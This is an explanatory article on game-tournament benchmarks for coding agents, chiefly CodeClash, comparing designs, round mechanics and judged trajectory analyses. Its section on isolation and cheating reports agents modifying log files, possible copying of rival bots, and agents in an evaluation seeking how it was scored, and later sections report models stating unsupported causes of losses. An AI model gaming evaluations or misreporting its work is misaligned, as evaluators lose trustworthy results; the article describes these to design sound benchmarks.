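# Game Tournaments as Benchmarks for Coding Agents That Revise Their Own Code Between Rounds

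## Background: programming games and coding agents

A game tournament for coding agents is a benchmark in which AI systems write programs that play a game against each other. After each round, each system receives the match records and can revise its program before the next round. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) ran 1,680 such tournaments among eight language models. One of its games, BattleSnake, is simple enough to illustrate the process.

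Two snakes move on an 11-by-11 grid. A snake loses a point of health every turn, and each time it eats, it regains health and grows by a square. It dies if it hits a wall or a snake's body. When two heads collide, the longer snake survives. The last snake alive wins. A Python file controls each snake. Every turn, the game passes the state of the board to a function in that file, and the function returns a direction, such as "up".

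Suppose a model writes a first BattleSnake program that heads for the nearest food and avoids any square that would kill it at once. The program loses most of its games. Before the next round, the model opens the log, which has one line per turn with the position, length and health of every snake, and reads the end of a few lost games. In several of them, its snake followed food into a pocket closed off by its own body and died a few moves later with plenty of health left. The model adds a flood fill, which counts the free squares the snake could reach from each neighbouring square before each move, and makes the program reject any move into a space too small for the snake. The model plays a few practice games against the old version and saves the file, and the new program plays in the next round. This example is invented, but the log format is real, and BattleSnake programmers commonly use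 flood fill.

Flood fill helps against any opponent. If the log had shown that this rival always turned towards food when its health ran low, the model could have written an ambush for that rival. That would be a strategic adaptation, meaning a change that uses evidence about a particular opponent to play better against it. Both kinds of change can raise the win rate in the next round, so the win rate alone is not enough to determine which kind the model made.

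### The parts of the system

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. A model cannot open a file or run a command on its own. It needs a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. This is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output as new text, keeps any memory and determines when to stop. An agent is a model together with its scaffold. The same model may perform differently in a different scaffold, so a benchmark score applies to the model and scaffold together.

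The bot is the program that the agent writes, here the snake. Once a match begins, the model cannot see the board or intervene, so its insights about the game affect play only as far as the code implements them.

The arena is the game engine that runs the bots against each other and records the result. A round has an edit phase, in which each agent works on its own files, and then a competition phase, in which the arena runs the bots. A tournament is a series of rounds in which each agent keeps its codebase from one round to the next, meaning its bot and any notes, tests or analysis scripts it has saved.

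### Games that programs play

People played programming games long before language models existed. In 1961 Victor Vyssotsky, Robert Morris and Douglas McIlroy wrote Darwin at Bell Labs, a game in which small machine-code programs competed to erase each other from a section of computer memory. The game ended after a few weeks, when Morris wrote a program that nobody could beat. A contest like this is informative only while somebody can still find a better program.

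Core War, which A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in May 1984, has lasted much longer. Two programs start at random places in a circular memory, which had 8,000 addresses in the original version. A simulator executes one instruction from each in turn, and a program loses when it has no executable instruction left, so programs attack by overwriting each other's code. The simplest program, IMP, is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address, moving through memory and overwriting whatever is in its path. Players soon countered it with IMP-STOMPER, an early example of code written for a known opponent. It is a pair of instructions that keeps writing a zero into the address just above itself, the only direction from which an IMP can arrive.

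The first international Core War tournament, held in Boston in 1986, drew 31 programs. A full set of pairings would have taken 465 battles, more than there was time for, so the organisers split the field into two divisions and brought the best of each together afterwards. The winner, as Dewdney recounts in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, was MICE, an eight-instruction program that made copies of itself. In the final, MICE drew all four battles with its main rival, CHANG1. It took the title because it beat the remaining finalist, MIDGET, while CHANG1 only drew with MIDGET. The same person wrote both MICE and MIDGET. First place depended partly on who else had entered, which is still a problem when ranking bots by their matches.

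Later games moved from memory addresses to more visible battlefields. Mathew Nelson began Robocode, in which each program drives a tank that scans, aims and fires, as a personal project in late 2000. According to Robocode's own history, IBM saw it as a way to promote the Java programming language and released it in July 2001. Battlecode started at MIT the same year. According to a guest column in The Tech (2025), the MIT newspaper, its founder was a student who was not good with hardware and had asked why the university's popular Lego robotics class had no virtual counterpart. Battlecode teams get the rules in early January and refine their programs between practice matches and tournaments through the month, while their opponents do the same. Benjamin Spector and Michael Truell created Halite, in which bots fight for territory on a grid, in 2016 and then developed it with the investment firm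 Two Sigma. Its first season attracted about 1,500 players. Screeps, an online game from the same period, has no separate matches. Its players write code for units in a shared world, and the code keeps running while the players are away.

These games are practical for testing agents. The rules are implemented in software, so an agent can check a rule by running the game, and it can test a new bot against an old one before the scored round. The arena software determines the winner, so no human judge or answer key is needed. The difficulty can also keep rising, because opponents can improve in response to a good bot. If an opponent never changes, though, an agent may eventually win every match, and further results then provide no more information than a test the agent has already passed.

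### Fixed-answer tests and direct play

Most coding benchmarks use a fixed standard of correctness. SWE-bench (2023), for example, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The benchmark then runs hidden unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The model solves the problem only if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and those that passed before still do.

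Two repairs that pass the same unit tests get the same mark, even if one is much better, and a system trying to improve on a passing repair gets no hint of what to do next. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason unit tests are an awkward fit for work on self-improving agents.

Fixed answers can also be wrong, or appear in a model's training data. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts had selected from 1,699, and it became a standard measure of coding ability for new model releases. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or faults in the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model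 had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned. Models also appeared to have seen some of the problems in training, since GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original human fix for some tasks.

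OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the second audit to July 2026 and describes the February decision as a retirement. Ganhotra sees the two episodes as one pattern, in which developers adopt a static benchmark, scores climb towards the top, and a newer benchmark replaces it.

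A tournament avoids some of the problems of benchmarks based on unit tests. It has no reference solution that a good program could fail to match, and it can separate two bots that both work. Memorisation remains a concern because strategy guides and winning programs for the older games have been online for decades, and a model may well have memorised them. However, a memorised bot must still beat a rival that may come from the same source. A tournament also lacks an absolute standard, since a bot can win because its opponent is poor, whereas passing a sound unit test shows that a particular fault is gone.

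The more familiar way to test a model on a game is direct play, in which the model chooses every move itself while the game is running, without a bot. *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow, September 2026) tested models this way on StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which both sides build an economy and an army in real time. OpenAI's Codex agent with the Astra model was the clear leader over 171 matches, winning all 18 of its games at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. Swerdlow nonetheless judged that no model played above beginner level, and that a beginner using one well-known early attack would have won every game.

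Much of the trouble was time. Older models tended to treat the game as if the sides took turns, and lost their bases while they were still reasoning. In one 43-minute match, Grok 4.6 produced more than 11,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, issued six batches of commands and never built a fighting unit. A poor result in such a test may mean that the model has no plan, or only that it is too slow to carry one out. Programming games separate planning from speed, because the model reasons in the edit phase and the bot then acts at the speed of ordinary software. The bot can also be reused after the match, so anyone can run a round-3 bot against a round-12 bot months later without using the model again. Direct play leaves only a recording, and a rematch means paying to run the model again.

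### What can improve between rounds

Results can improve over a tournament because of changes to the bot, the software the agent runs on (its scaffold), or the model's weights. In bot revision, as in the BattleSnake example, the agent edits the program that plays the game, but the agent itself stays the same. In scaffold revision, the agent edits its scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed. It might rewrite its own standing instructions or build a permanent tool that finds the fatal move in any lost game. Such a tool could also help in Halite. In weight training, developers train the model further on the record of its matches. If this works, the model writes better bots even with its old scaffold and an empty folder.

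Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey from August, put the distinction in symbols. They write the agent at step $t$ as

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\mathcal{S}_t, \mathcal{H}_t, \theta_t),$$

where $\mathcal{S}_t$ stands for stored assets such as memory, skills and tools, $\mathcal{H}_t$ for the architecture that organises the work, and $\theta_t$ for the model's weights. The scaffold covers the first two. When the agent works on a task $q$ in an environment $\mathcal{E}$, the outcome is

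$$(z_t, \tau_t, f_t) = \text{Execute}(\mathcal{A}_t, q, \mathcal{E}).$$

Here $z_t$ is the software the agent produces, $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent did, and $f_t$ is the feedback. In a tournament, $z_t$ is the bot, and the match logs are part of $f_t$. An unchanged $\mathcal{A}_t$ can produce a better $z_t$. Zhou and colleagues say an agent evolves only if it turns its experience into a new $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$, uses the change in later work, and does that work better as a result. They class even AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, as task solving by this standard.

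Notes are a borderline case. An agent that writes "this opponent never leaves the left edge" into a file and reads it in the next round has given itself a memory, which is one of the assets in $\mathcal{S}_t$. In *CodeClash*, the agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it saves in such files. But the notes concern one game and usually one opponent, and they stay in that tournament's folder. The agent also starts every round with the same instructions, tools and control loop. It seems fairest to treat such notes as part of bot revision unless the agent carries them into other work.

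"Self-improvement" often means only that a model revises its bot. Most tournaments that use the label seem to be of this kind, though nobody appears to have counted. LayerLens' *Stratix Cup Season 1* (2026) applies it to a June knockout contest among sixteen models, each managing a simulated football team, with a timed session to prepare before every match. On that description, it was the team that got better or worse from match to match. Yang and colleagues hope that *CodeClash*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, will become a training ground for self-improving agents, but the models and the scaffold did not change during their own tournaments.

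After fifteen rounds of revision, the bot may be far stronger, but the same agent, given a new game, starts from where it did before. Recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one, would require a change to the agent's own ability to make improvements. To detect any change in the agent, Zhou and colleagues ask for a comparison between the updated agent and a frozen copy of its earlier self, under equal conditions, on tasks not used in the update. A rising win rate within one tournament cannot replace that comparison, because a better bot is enough to explain it.

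## How a tournament round works

In a CodeClash tournament, two agents play 15 rounds of the same game against each other. Yang and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025 and ran it with eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Grok Code Fast 1. Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each of six games, for a total of 25,200 rounds.

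All eight models used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. Yang and colleagues avoided scaffolds with more tools because developers often tune them to particular models and benchmarks. The choice seems to have mattered little, since giving three of the models a richer scaffold, with a file viewer and code search, changed their best results against ranked human-written bots by at most two places.

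### From the starting files to the match logs

Before the first round, both agents receive identical codebases, each in its own Docker container (an isolated software environment). The codebase contains the game's documentation, a working copy of the game engine and a simple bot that already plays by the rules. Either agent could enter this bot unchanged. Each agent must work out from the files which commands start a practice game.

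The prompt describes the game in a few sentences. For RobotRumble, it says the model will program a team of robots to move and attack on a grid over 100 turns. The full rules are in the documentation folder. The prompt also points to a folder of past match logs and another of the agent's own edits, and it suggests building analysis tools, testing several versions of the bot and keeping track of strategies. It gives at most a few general words on how to play. The Core War description, for example, names replicators, scanners and bombers as clever tactics but does not explain how to write one. Yang and colleagues kept the prompt short to see whether a model would find out what it did not know.

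The edit phase proceeds in turns. In each turn the model writes a short passage of reasoning and exactly one shell command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. The command might print the end of a log, change a line of the bot or start a batch of practice games. A model may chain several commands into one, and it can write a long script in one turn and run it in the next, so a single turn can cover a lot of work. Each command runs in a fresh shell, so changing folders in one turn has no effect on the next. If a reply contains no command, or two separate ones, the scaffold returns an error message with the correct format.

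The phase ends when the model signals that it is finished, when it has used 30 turns, or when the round has cost $1 in model fees. After every command, the scaffold reports the turns used and the cost so far. No agent reached the $1 limit, but some models regularly came close to the turn limit. If a model is still rewriting its bot when its turns run out, it has to play with the unfinished version, which the prompt warns against.

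The competition phase takes place in another container, the arena. The software copies both codebases into it and checks that each contains a usable bot. A BattleSnake bot needs a file called `main.py` with a `move` function, and a RoboCode tank has to compile. If only one bot passes the check, its agent wins the round without a game. If neither passes, the round is a tie. Agents cannot repair a bot at this stage, so an agent sometimes wins a round only because its rival broke its own program.

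When both bots work, the software shuffles the order of the players. Yang and colleagues added this step after a test that played two copies of the unchanged starting bot against each other for 25 rounds in every game. One position had an advantage only in MIT's Battlecode 2025, which the software supports but is not one of the six games in the main experiment. After the shuffle was added, the win rate in that game returned to about 50%.

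The arena then runs the game repeatedly, usually 1,000 times, because the same two bots can produce different results from one game to the next. The bot that wins the most games wins the round, however small the margin. Poker is scored by money won instead.

A thousand games are enough to identify a clearly better bot. Suppose that games are independent and cannot end in a draw, and that the better bot wins each one with probability $p$. Over $n$ games, its share of wins then varies by chance with a standard deviation of

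$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 games between nearly equal bots. A bot that wins 55% of games in the long run will win more than 99.9% of its rounds. At 51% it will still lose about a quarter of them, and two identical bots will produce a "winner" about 97 times in 100. A list of rounds won and lost therefore mixes solid victories with near coin tosses. The margins are in the logs, and the log viewer that comes with CodeClash calculates whether a given round's result is statistically significant.

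Finally, the software copies the logs into both agents' codebases, and the next edit phase begins with the same prompt.

### The six arenas

BattleSnake, Core War, Halite and RoboCode are versions of games that people wrote programs to play before language models did. RobotRumble is also a game for human programmers. New robots appear every ten turns, each with five points of health. An attack removes one point, so five robots attacking together can destroy an enemy in one turn. The sixth arena is no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker where players hold two private cards, share five public ones and may bet any amount up to everything they have.

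| Arena | The bot's goal | Language | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | Outlast the other snake | Python | The whole board at every turn |
| Core War | Stop the other program from running in shared memory | Redcode | Mostly the result and how long each program survived |
| Halite | Hold the most territory at the end | C, C++, OCaml or Rust | The turn count, the final ranking and the location of a replay |
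| Poker | Win the most money | Python | Every bet, every card and the change in chips |
| RoboCode | Outscore the other tank | Java | Point totals for survival, bullet damage and ramming |
| RobotRumble | Have more robots left after 100 turns | JavaScript | The grid after every turn |

The differences between the logs affect what an agent can learn. A BattleSnake agent can follow a lost game turn by turn, while a RoboCode agent gets only a summary. In one sample from Yang and colleagues, the winning tank leads by 886 points to 768 for bullet damage and by 300 to 200 for survival. The losing agent can see from these totals that its rival did better, but not whether the rival aimed more accurately or moved less predictably. To find out, it would have to run its own experiments, and it cannot run them against the rival's actual bot.

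Poker logs are unusually informative because they include both players' private cards. An agent can look up what its opponent held each time the opponent made a large bet and calculate how often the opponent bluffs. Human players rarely get that information, since a player who folds normally keeps the cards hidden. Comparisons between arenas should account for this, because missing information is a weaker explanation for a model's failure to adapt in poker than in RoboCode.

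### Memory, feedback and hidden code

CodeClash limits what an agent knows in three ways. The first is a rule that Yang and colleagues call "codebase-as-memory": the model carries over to the next round only what it leaves in its files, such as a note, a script or a comment in the bot's code. This tests whether the model can judge what it will need in the next round, when it will remember nothing else. The prompt includes the advice "If you'd hate to repeat a step next round, encode it now".

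Suppose an agent discovers in round 3 that its rival's tank always retreats to the same corner, and adds a few lines of code to exploit this. If it leaves no explanation, the model that opens the file in round 4 will see lines with no apparent purpose and may delete them, losing a correct adaptation. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the model had never understood its opponent.

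The rule is somewhat looser in practice than its name suggests. Even if the model has written no notes, the codebase contains the history of the agent's edits and the logs of all earlier rounds, so a careful model could reconstruct most of what it had done. But reading the history uses up turns, and a good note would have given the model the same information in one.

The second rule makes the match logs the only source of new information about the contest. The agent isn't told why it lost or what to change. The logs run to gigabytes, far more than a model can read directly, so to learn how its bot usually loses, the agent has to write a program that searches them. It can also create evidence by playing practice games against older versions of its bot or against an imitation of the rival, though the imitation can only be as accurate as the agent's reading of the logs.

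Under the third rule, an agent can see how its rival's bot behaves but not the bot's code. Yang and colleagues chose this rule because competing developers usually work separately and can keep their code closed, and they lifted it in a separate experiment. The rule also prevents the easiest way to improve, which is copying the winner's code.

In Core War, an opponent's code may not be fully hidden. The sample log that Yang and colleagues print for that game begins with a full listing of a program's instructions. If the logs from actual rounds do the same, an agent could read its opponent's program without breaking any rule.

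These rules make CodeClash demanding but make failures harder to interpret. An agent that keeps losing to the same trick may have missed the evidence, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or drawn the right conclusion but failed to leave a note. Distinguishing these cases requires examining what the agent did in the edit phase.

### Other tournament designs

In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), each agent first writes a bot from the rules and a minimal example. After the first round, every agent receives the complete match logs, a leaderboard and the code of all its competitors. The main experiments last four rounds, and two longer runs last seven. The games are chess, bridge, Texas Hold'em and Gomoku (five in a row). In two further tasks, agents try to make software run faster.

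Agents can read each other's code, so studying a successful rival is part of the task. Before writing its third-round poker bot, Anthropic's Claude Code agent searched the tournament report for win counts, found 35 for OpenAI's Codex, 30 for Google's Gemini CLI and 10 for itself, and then read the two leaders' code. CATArena can therefore show whether an agent recognises a better idea and uses it. But a higher score may also come from copying. In poker, the agents running Doubao-Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-3.1 abandoned their first-round strategies and imitated a competitor's.

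CATArena runs far fewer games per pair than CodeClash and controls luck by balancing the conditions. Each pair plays 8 games of Gomoku or 16 of chess, and the bots swap colours after every game. In bridge, both sides play the same deals from opposite seats. Poker is too random for so few games, so the bots play 100 tournaments with up to 12 players at a table. A bot that crashes automatically folds in poker and resigns in chess or Gomoku. In the first round of chess, every move by DeepSeek's bot produced an error, and the bot scored zero.

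The larger uncertainty comes from the agents. Because of the cost, Fu and colleagues ran each complete tournament only once. They repeated the first two rounds four times and describe the resulting rankings as stable. But in their figures for the four games, the standard deviation of an agent's rank is more than one place in roughly half of the cases. That is a lot in groups of five or six agents, and it suggests that a single four-round history is weak evidence of how a model would usually develop.

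LLM Skirmish, which appeared on 4 February 2026, uses a strategy game adapted from Screeps. Each side starts with one fighter, three workers and a building that produces units, and wins by destroying the enemy's building. If neither side does so within 2,000 frames, the score determines the winner. Five models competed in the first edition: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. They worked in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold not built around any of them.

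An LLM Skirmish tournament lasts five rounds, and each agent plays every opponent once per round. From the second round on, an agent can read the results of its own four matches from the round before, whereas a CodeClash agent can study a thousand games against one opponent. With so few matches, luck may lead an agent to keep a bad change or drop a good one. To compensate, LLM Skirmish afterwards plays all 125 submitted scripts against each other, but this is too late to help the agents.

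The design is more tolerant of broken code. If a script fails the validity check, the agent sees the error message and has up to three attempts to fix it before the round goes ahead. The design also seems to allow higher spending, since Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.12 per round on average, about four times the CodeClash limit.

The AI Arena on yare.io, a site for programming matches that last less than three minutes, separates practice from competition. A model goes through ten cycles of writing a bot, playing it against a fixed reference bot and reviewing the result. The finished bots then play a round robin, in which each bot plays every other. An earlier version had no such cycles. In a March 2026 thread on *Show HN*, where members of the forum Hacker News present their own projects, a commenter objected that it was unfair to compare the models' bots with human-written ones if people could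 watch games and models could not. The site's creator agreed and was looking for a way to add feedback. A first attempt, in which models revised their bots after reading a short report on the game, had brought only marginal improvement.

In the newer version, the models get plenty of feedback, but none of it is about the opponents they will face in the round robin. A model may learn to beat the reference bot by exploiting its particular patterns of play, which could be useless against other bots. If the model's bot does well in the round robin, it is probably because it plays better in general. The AI Arena is therefore a better measure of ordinary programming improvement than of strategic adaptation to a competitor.

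*ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) also has rounds, revisions and tournaments, but its models never see match results before revising their code. It tested 18 models released between September 2024 and June 2025 on nine games and puzzles. A model writes a bot, and the software runs unit tests on it. If the bot fails, the model receives the errors and may revise the code up to three times to fix them. The bots then play a tournament. Each of the five rounds repeats the same experiment, with the model writing a new bot from scratch.

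ProxyWar is therefore not one of the tournaments in which agents learn from play. It is useful for measuring how well models do without that experience. Peng and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.23) between a model's success on the initial unit tests and its rank in competition. In Sudoku, for example, GPT-4.1 wrote a solver with sophisticated search rules, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote a plain one that tried numbers and backed up when it got stuck. GPT-4.1's solver ran almost 28 times slower and did worse. Match results would have shown the problem at once, and a model in one of the other designs could have revised its code in response.

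| Benchmark | Rounds | What the agent sees before it revises | Opponents | Edit budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeClash | 15 | Logs of its own past rounds and the history of its edits | One rival throughout | 30 turns and $1 per round |
| CATArena | 4, or 7 in longer runs | All match logs, the leaderboard and everyone's code | All other agents in the group | No turn limit stated for the games |
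| LLM Skirmish | 5 | Results of its own matches in the previous round | Four rivals, one match each per round | No turn limit stated; three attempts to pass validation |
| yare.io's AI Arena | 10 practice cycles, then a round robin | Its games against the reference bot | The reference bot, then all other models' bots | Ten cycles |
| ProxyWar | 5, each with a new bot | Unit-test errors, but no match results | All other models' bots | Up to three repairs per bot |

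Because the benchmarks differ in what agents can see, "improved over the tournament" can mean different things. In CodeClash, a model improves by learning from one rival's play, while in CATArena it may improve by borrowing from all its competitors. Results from one benchmark can support those from another only if the comparison accounts for what each agent could see.

### Isolation and cheating

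A win is evidence of good programming only if the agent had no easier way to get it. If a rival's codebase is on the same disk, an agent with a command line can copy it with one command. CodeClash and LLM Skirmish prevent this by giving every agent its own container. Copying would be legitimate in CATArena, so whether it counts as cheating depends on the benchmark. In Core War, an agent with internet access could also download a strong human-written program from a public archive.

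Agents need the game engine for practice, so it is harder to keep from them. CodeClash gives each agent a copy and plays the scored games separately, in the arena container. An agent that changed the rules in its own copy would get misleading practice results but would not affect the scored games. Yang and colleagues also saw some models modify the log files in their codebases. This could corrupt the evidence available for later rounds, but it could not alter results that the software had already recorded outside the codebases.

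Bots need to be isolated during matches, as agents are during the edit phase, because the arena runs whatever code the agents wrote. A bot with disk access could open its opponent's file during a match, and it might change the score if the scoring code ran in the same place with the same permissions. ProxyWar runs each bot as a separate process with memory and time limits, restricts its access to files and the network, and penalizes violations, for example with a forfeit. CodeClash puts both codebases in one arena container, and a sample Halite log lists the two bots in neighbouring folders. Yang and colleagues do not describe a barrier between them, but they also report no bot that exploited the shared container.

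Agents sometimes look for such openings. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that July had looked for information about how it was scored.

Match results alone would not expose this kind of behaviour, since a win by a bot built from a stolen file looks like any other win. Researchers have to check the commands the agent ran to see whether it opened a file it should not have seen. They also have to read the code it submitted, because only the code can show whether the bot was written to interfere with a match.

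## What agents do when they revise their code

The commands an agent runs in the edit phase also show how it tries to improve its bot. The record of one edit phase, called a trajectory, contains every command, its output and the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. CodeClash produced 50,400 trajectories, too many for people to read, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, as a judge to answer fixed questions about individual trajectories. The main questions were whether the agent had evidence for its changes, whether it made unsupported claims about why it lost, and whether it tested the new code. The answers cover eight models from 2025.

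### Reading the log and explaining the loss

The agents had little trouble with the command line itself. Between 10% and 16% of commands failed, depending on the model, and the command after a failure worked more than 80% of the time.

Models had more trouble getting useful information out of the logs. They often read only the first lines of one log file or calculated only the win rate of the last round. In BattleSnake, the first lines show two healthy snakes at the start of a game, while the fatal move is at the end.

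The judge decided whether an edit was grounded by comparing the final changes to the bot with everything the agent had seen in that round. For example, a log of a snake starving would justify a more aggressive search for food, but a low win rate alone would not justify any particular change because it does not show what went wrong. Most edits by the two Claude Sonnet models were grounded. Every other model made ungrounded edits in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%.

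An ungrounded edit can still improve a bot. If an agent adds flood fill because it knows that good snakes use it, the edit has no support from the logs but will probably help. o3 still finished third among the eight models. The definition also excludes old notes as evidence, so if an agent finds a fault in round 4, writes it down and repairs it in round 5, the repair counts as ungrounded.

In other ways the definition is lenient. An edit counted as grounded if the evidence could have motivated it, even if the agent hadn't used that evidence. Rounds where the agent left its bot unchanged also counted as grounded, and these became more common late in a tournament. Among rounds where the agent did change its bot, the ungrounded share must therefore be at least as high as the published figure.

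To find unsupported explanations, the judge also read the model's reasoning. It flagged a claim if the model stated it as a concrete fact, could not have inferred it from what it had seen, and could have checked it. The judge's instructions give the example of an agent that blames a collision with a wall when it has seen only that it lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about the cause of a loss in 17% of rounds overall and 46% of BattleSnake rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 34% of BattleSnake rounds. In most of these cases, the model misread a log or read too much into it.

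Claude Sonnet 4.5 made these mistakes even though it often checked the results of its games. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, 2026) sorted the agents' commands in the original BattleSnake trajectories by purpose. About 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's commands checked round results, and another 18% opened records of individual games. For Qwen3 Coder, which came last in CodeClash, the figures were 5% and 0.4%.

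It is hard to compare how often models make unsupported claims about their losses, because an agent that writes more has more chances to make one. OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning, so the visible part averaged just under 19 words per turn, compared with roughly 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge could not flag false claims in o3's hidden reasoning.

### Changing the code and checking the change

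o3 typically edited two files and 51 lines per round. The Claude Sonnet models and Qwen3 Coder usually changed more than 400 lines, though some of these were in tests, notes and spare versions of the bot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 23 of its 30 turns, while GPT-5 and o3 usually stopped after 15. Most models wrote the main logic of their bots early and later made small fixes, adjusted parameters or left the bot alone.

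A model's bots from different tournaments became less alike as the rounds went on. Yang and colleagues used a text-similarity score from 0 to 1 to compare the ten BattleSnake bots that each model wrote against the same rival. GPT-5's average fell from 0.41 in round 1 to 0.16 in round 15. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of creativity. But arbitrary edits would also make the bots less alike, so the drop does not show that the models were responding to what happened in the matches.

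Yang and colleagues found that win rate did not correlate with the number of files edited, the size of the edits, the length of the reasoning or the number of turns. If they compared the eight models' averages, they could have detected only a strong relationship, because a correlation across eight points has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

How an agent uses its turns may matter more than how many it uses. Zhang links diagnosis and error checking to higher win rates in BattleSnake, although stronger models also differ in many other ways. Zhang also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories, rewritten to state what the agent had observed and why it acted. After training, the share of the smaller model's commands that checked results rose from 1% to 22%, and it beat the original model by nine rounds to three, with one tie. Better diagnosis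 may not fully explain this result, because the model may also have learned from Claude how to write a better snake.

A second version, trained to favour edits followed by checks, ran more tests than the untrained model but lost to it six rounds to three, with three ties. Zhang left out rounds in which a bot failed outright, and most of those failures were the untrained model's. The score therefore doesn't reflect the main benefit of checking, which is to avoid submitting broken code. It still suggests that a model can check its work more often without finding better strategies.

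In CodeClash, a change counted as tested if the new bot did well in a practice game whose result the agent saw, or if it passed a unit test of the new behaviour. As with grounding, a round without a change counted as tested. Testing rates were low, even though every agent could run practice games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one round in five. Testing was particularly rare in RoboCode.

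### How reliable the labels are

To check the judge, three of the CodeClash authors independently labelled 100 trajectories, sampled across models and arenas. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator gives each answer. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

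| Question | Kappa among the three authors | Kappa between GPT-5 and the authors' majority | Same answer from GPT-5 and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the changes grounded? | 0.770 | 0.815 | 91% |
| Was there an unsupported explanation of a loss? | 0.675 | 0.737 | 88% |
| Were the changes tested? | 0.770 | 0.845 | 94% |

The judge matches people 94% of the time, so its errors are very unlikely to explain the large differences between models, such as the gap between 56% and 20% in tested changes. The ranking of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (56%) above GPT-5 (50%) is less certain. The sample is also too small to confirm results for one model in one arena, such as the 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in BattleSnake, because each combination has only about two trajectories.

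The rates of unsupported explanations are the least reliable. GPT-5 disagreed with the authors' majority judgment on 12 of the 100 trajectories, which is a lot when the rate itself is 17%. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If GPT-5 had flagged seven cases that the authors did not and missed five that they did, the overall rate would be only two percentage points too high. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5 was slightly more likely than they were to flag a case, and they therefore call their rates conservative. This seems backwards, since flagging too much makes the rates too high.

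The human check also used the same definitions as the GPT-5 judge. It shows that the judge applied them much as the authors did, but a sensible change based on general knowledge would still count as an ungrounded edit.

### Notes and leftover files

The Claude Sonnet models left the most notes for the next round. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini wrote more in early rounds than in later ones, and o3 changed fewer than ten lines of notes per round on average. Notes can also preserve mistakes. If a model writes down a guess about a loss as fact, it may build on that guess in the next round with no record of how weak the evidence was.

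Agents also left behind many files that they never used again. The number of new files grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament on average and GPT-5 created 21, while o3 created fewer than five. About 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's files and 15 of GPT-5's went unused after the round they were made in. Much of GPT-5's total was output from Core War that it never deleted. In one BattleSnake tournament, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with 52 files. Thirteen had names beginning "analyze_", and most of those did the same job on different logs.

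This clutter does not seem to have made agents lose games. The top-ranked model made the most files, and o3, which made the fewest, came third. The arena does not run leftover scripts, and nobody has to maintain the codebase after round 15. If writing a new script takes one turn and finding and adapting an old one takes two, a disposable script may be the better choice. But an agent that rewrites the same analysis every round never builds up a better tool, which would be more useful in a longer project.

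Mess inside the program itself is more likely to cause trouble. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write a program and then extend it through several sets of new requirements. As in CodeClash, an agent kept its files but not its earlier conversation. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, and measured how much of each program's complexity sat in functions that were already complicated:

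$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} m(f)}{\sum_f m(f)}, \qquad m(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}.$$

In this formula, $CC(f)$ is the number of independent paths through function $f$, and $L(f)$ is its length in lines. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Instructions to write clean code made the agents' initial code tidier but did not slow its decline.

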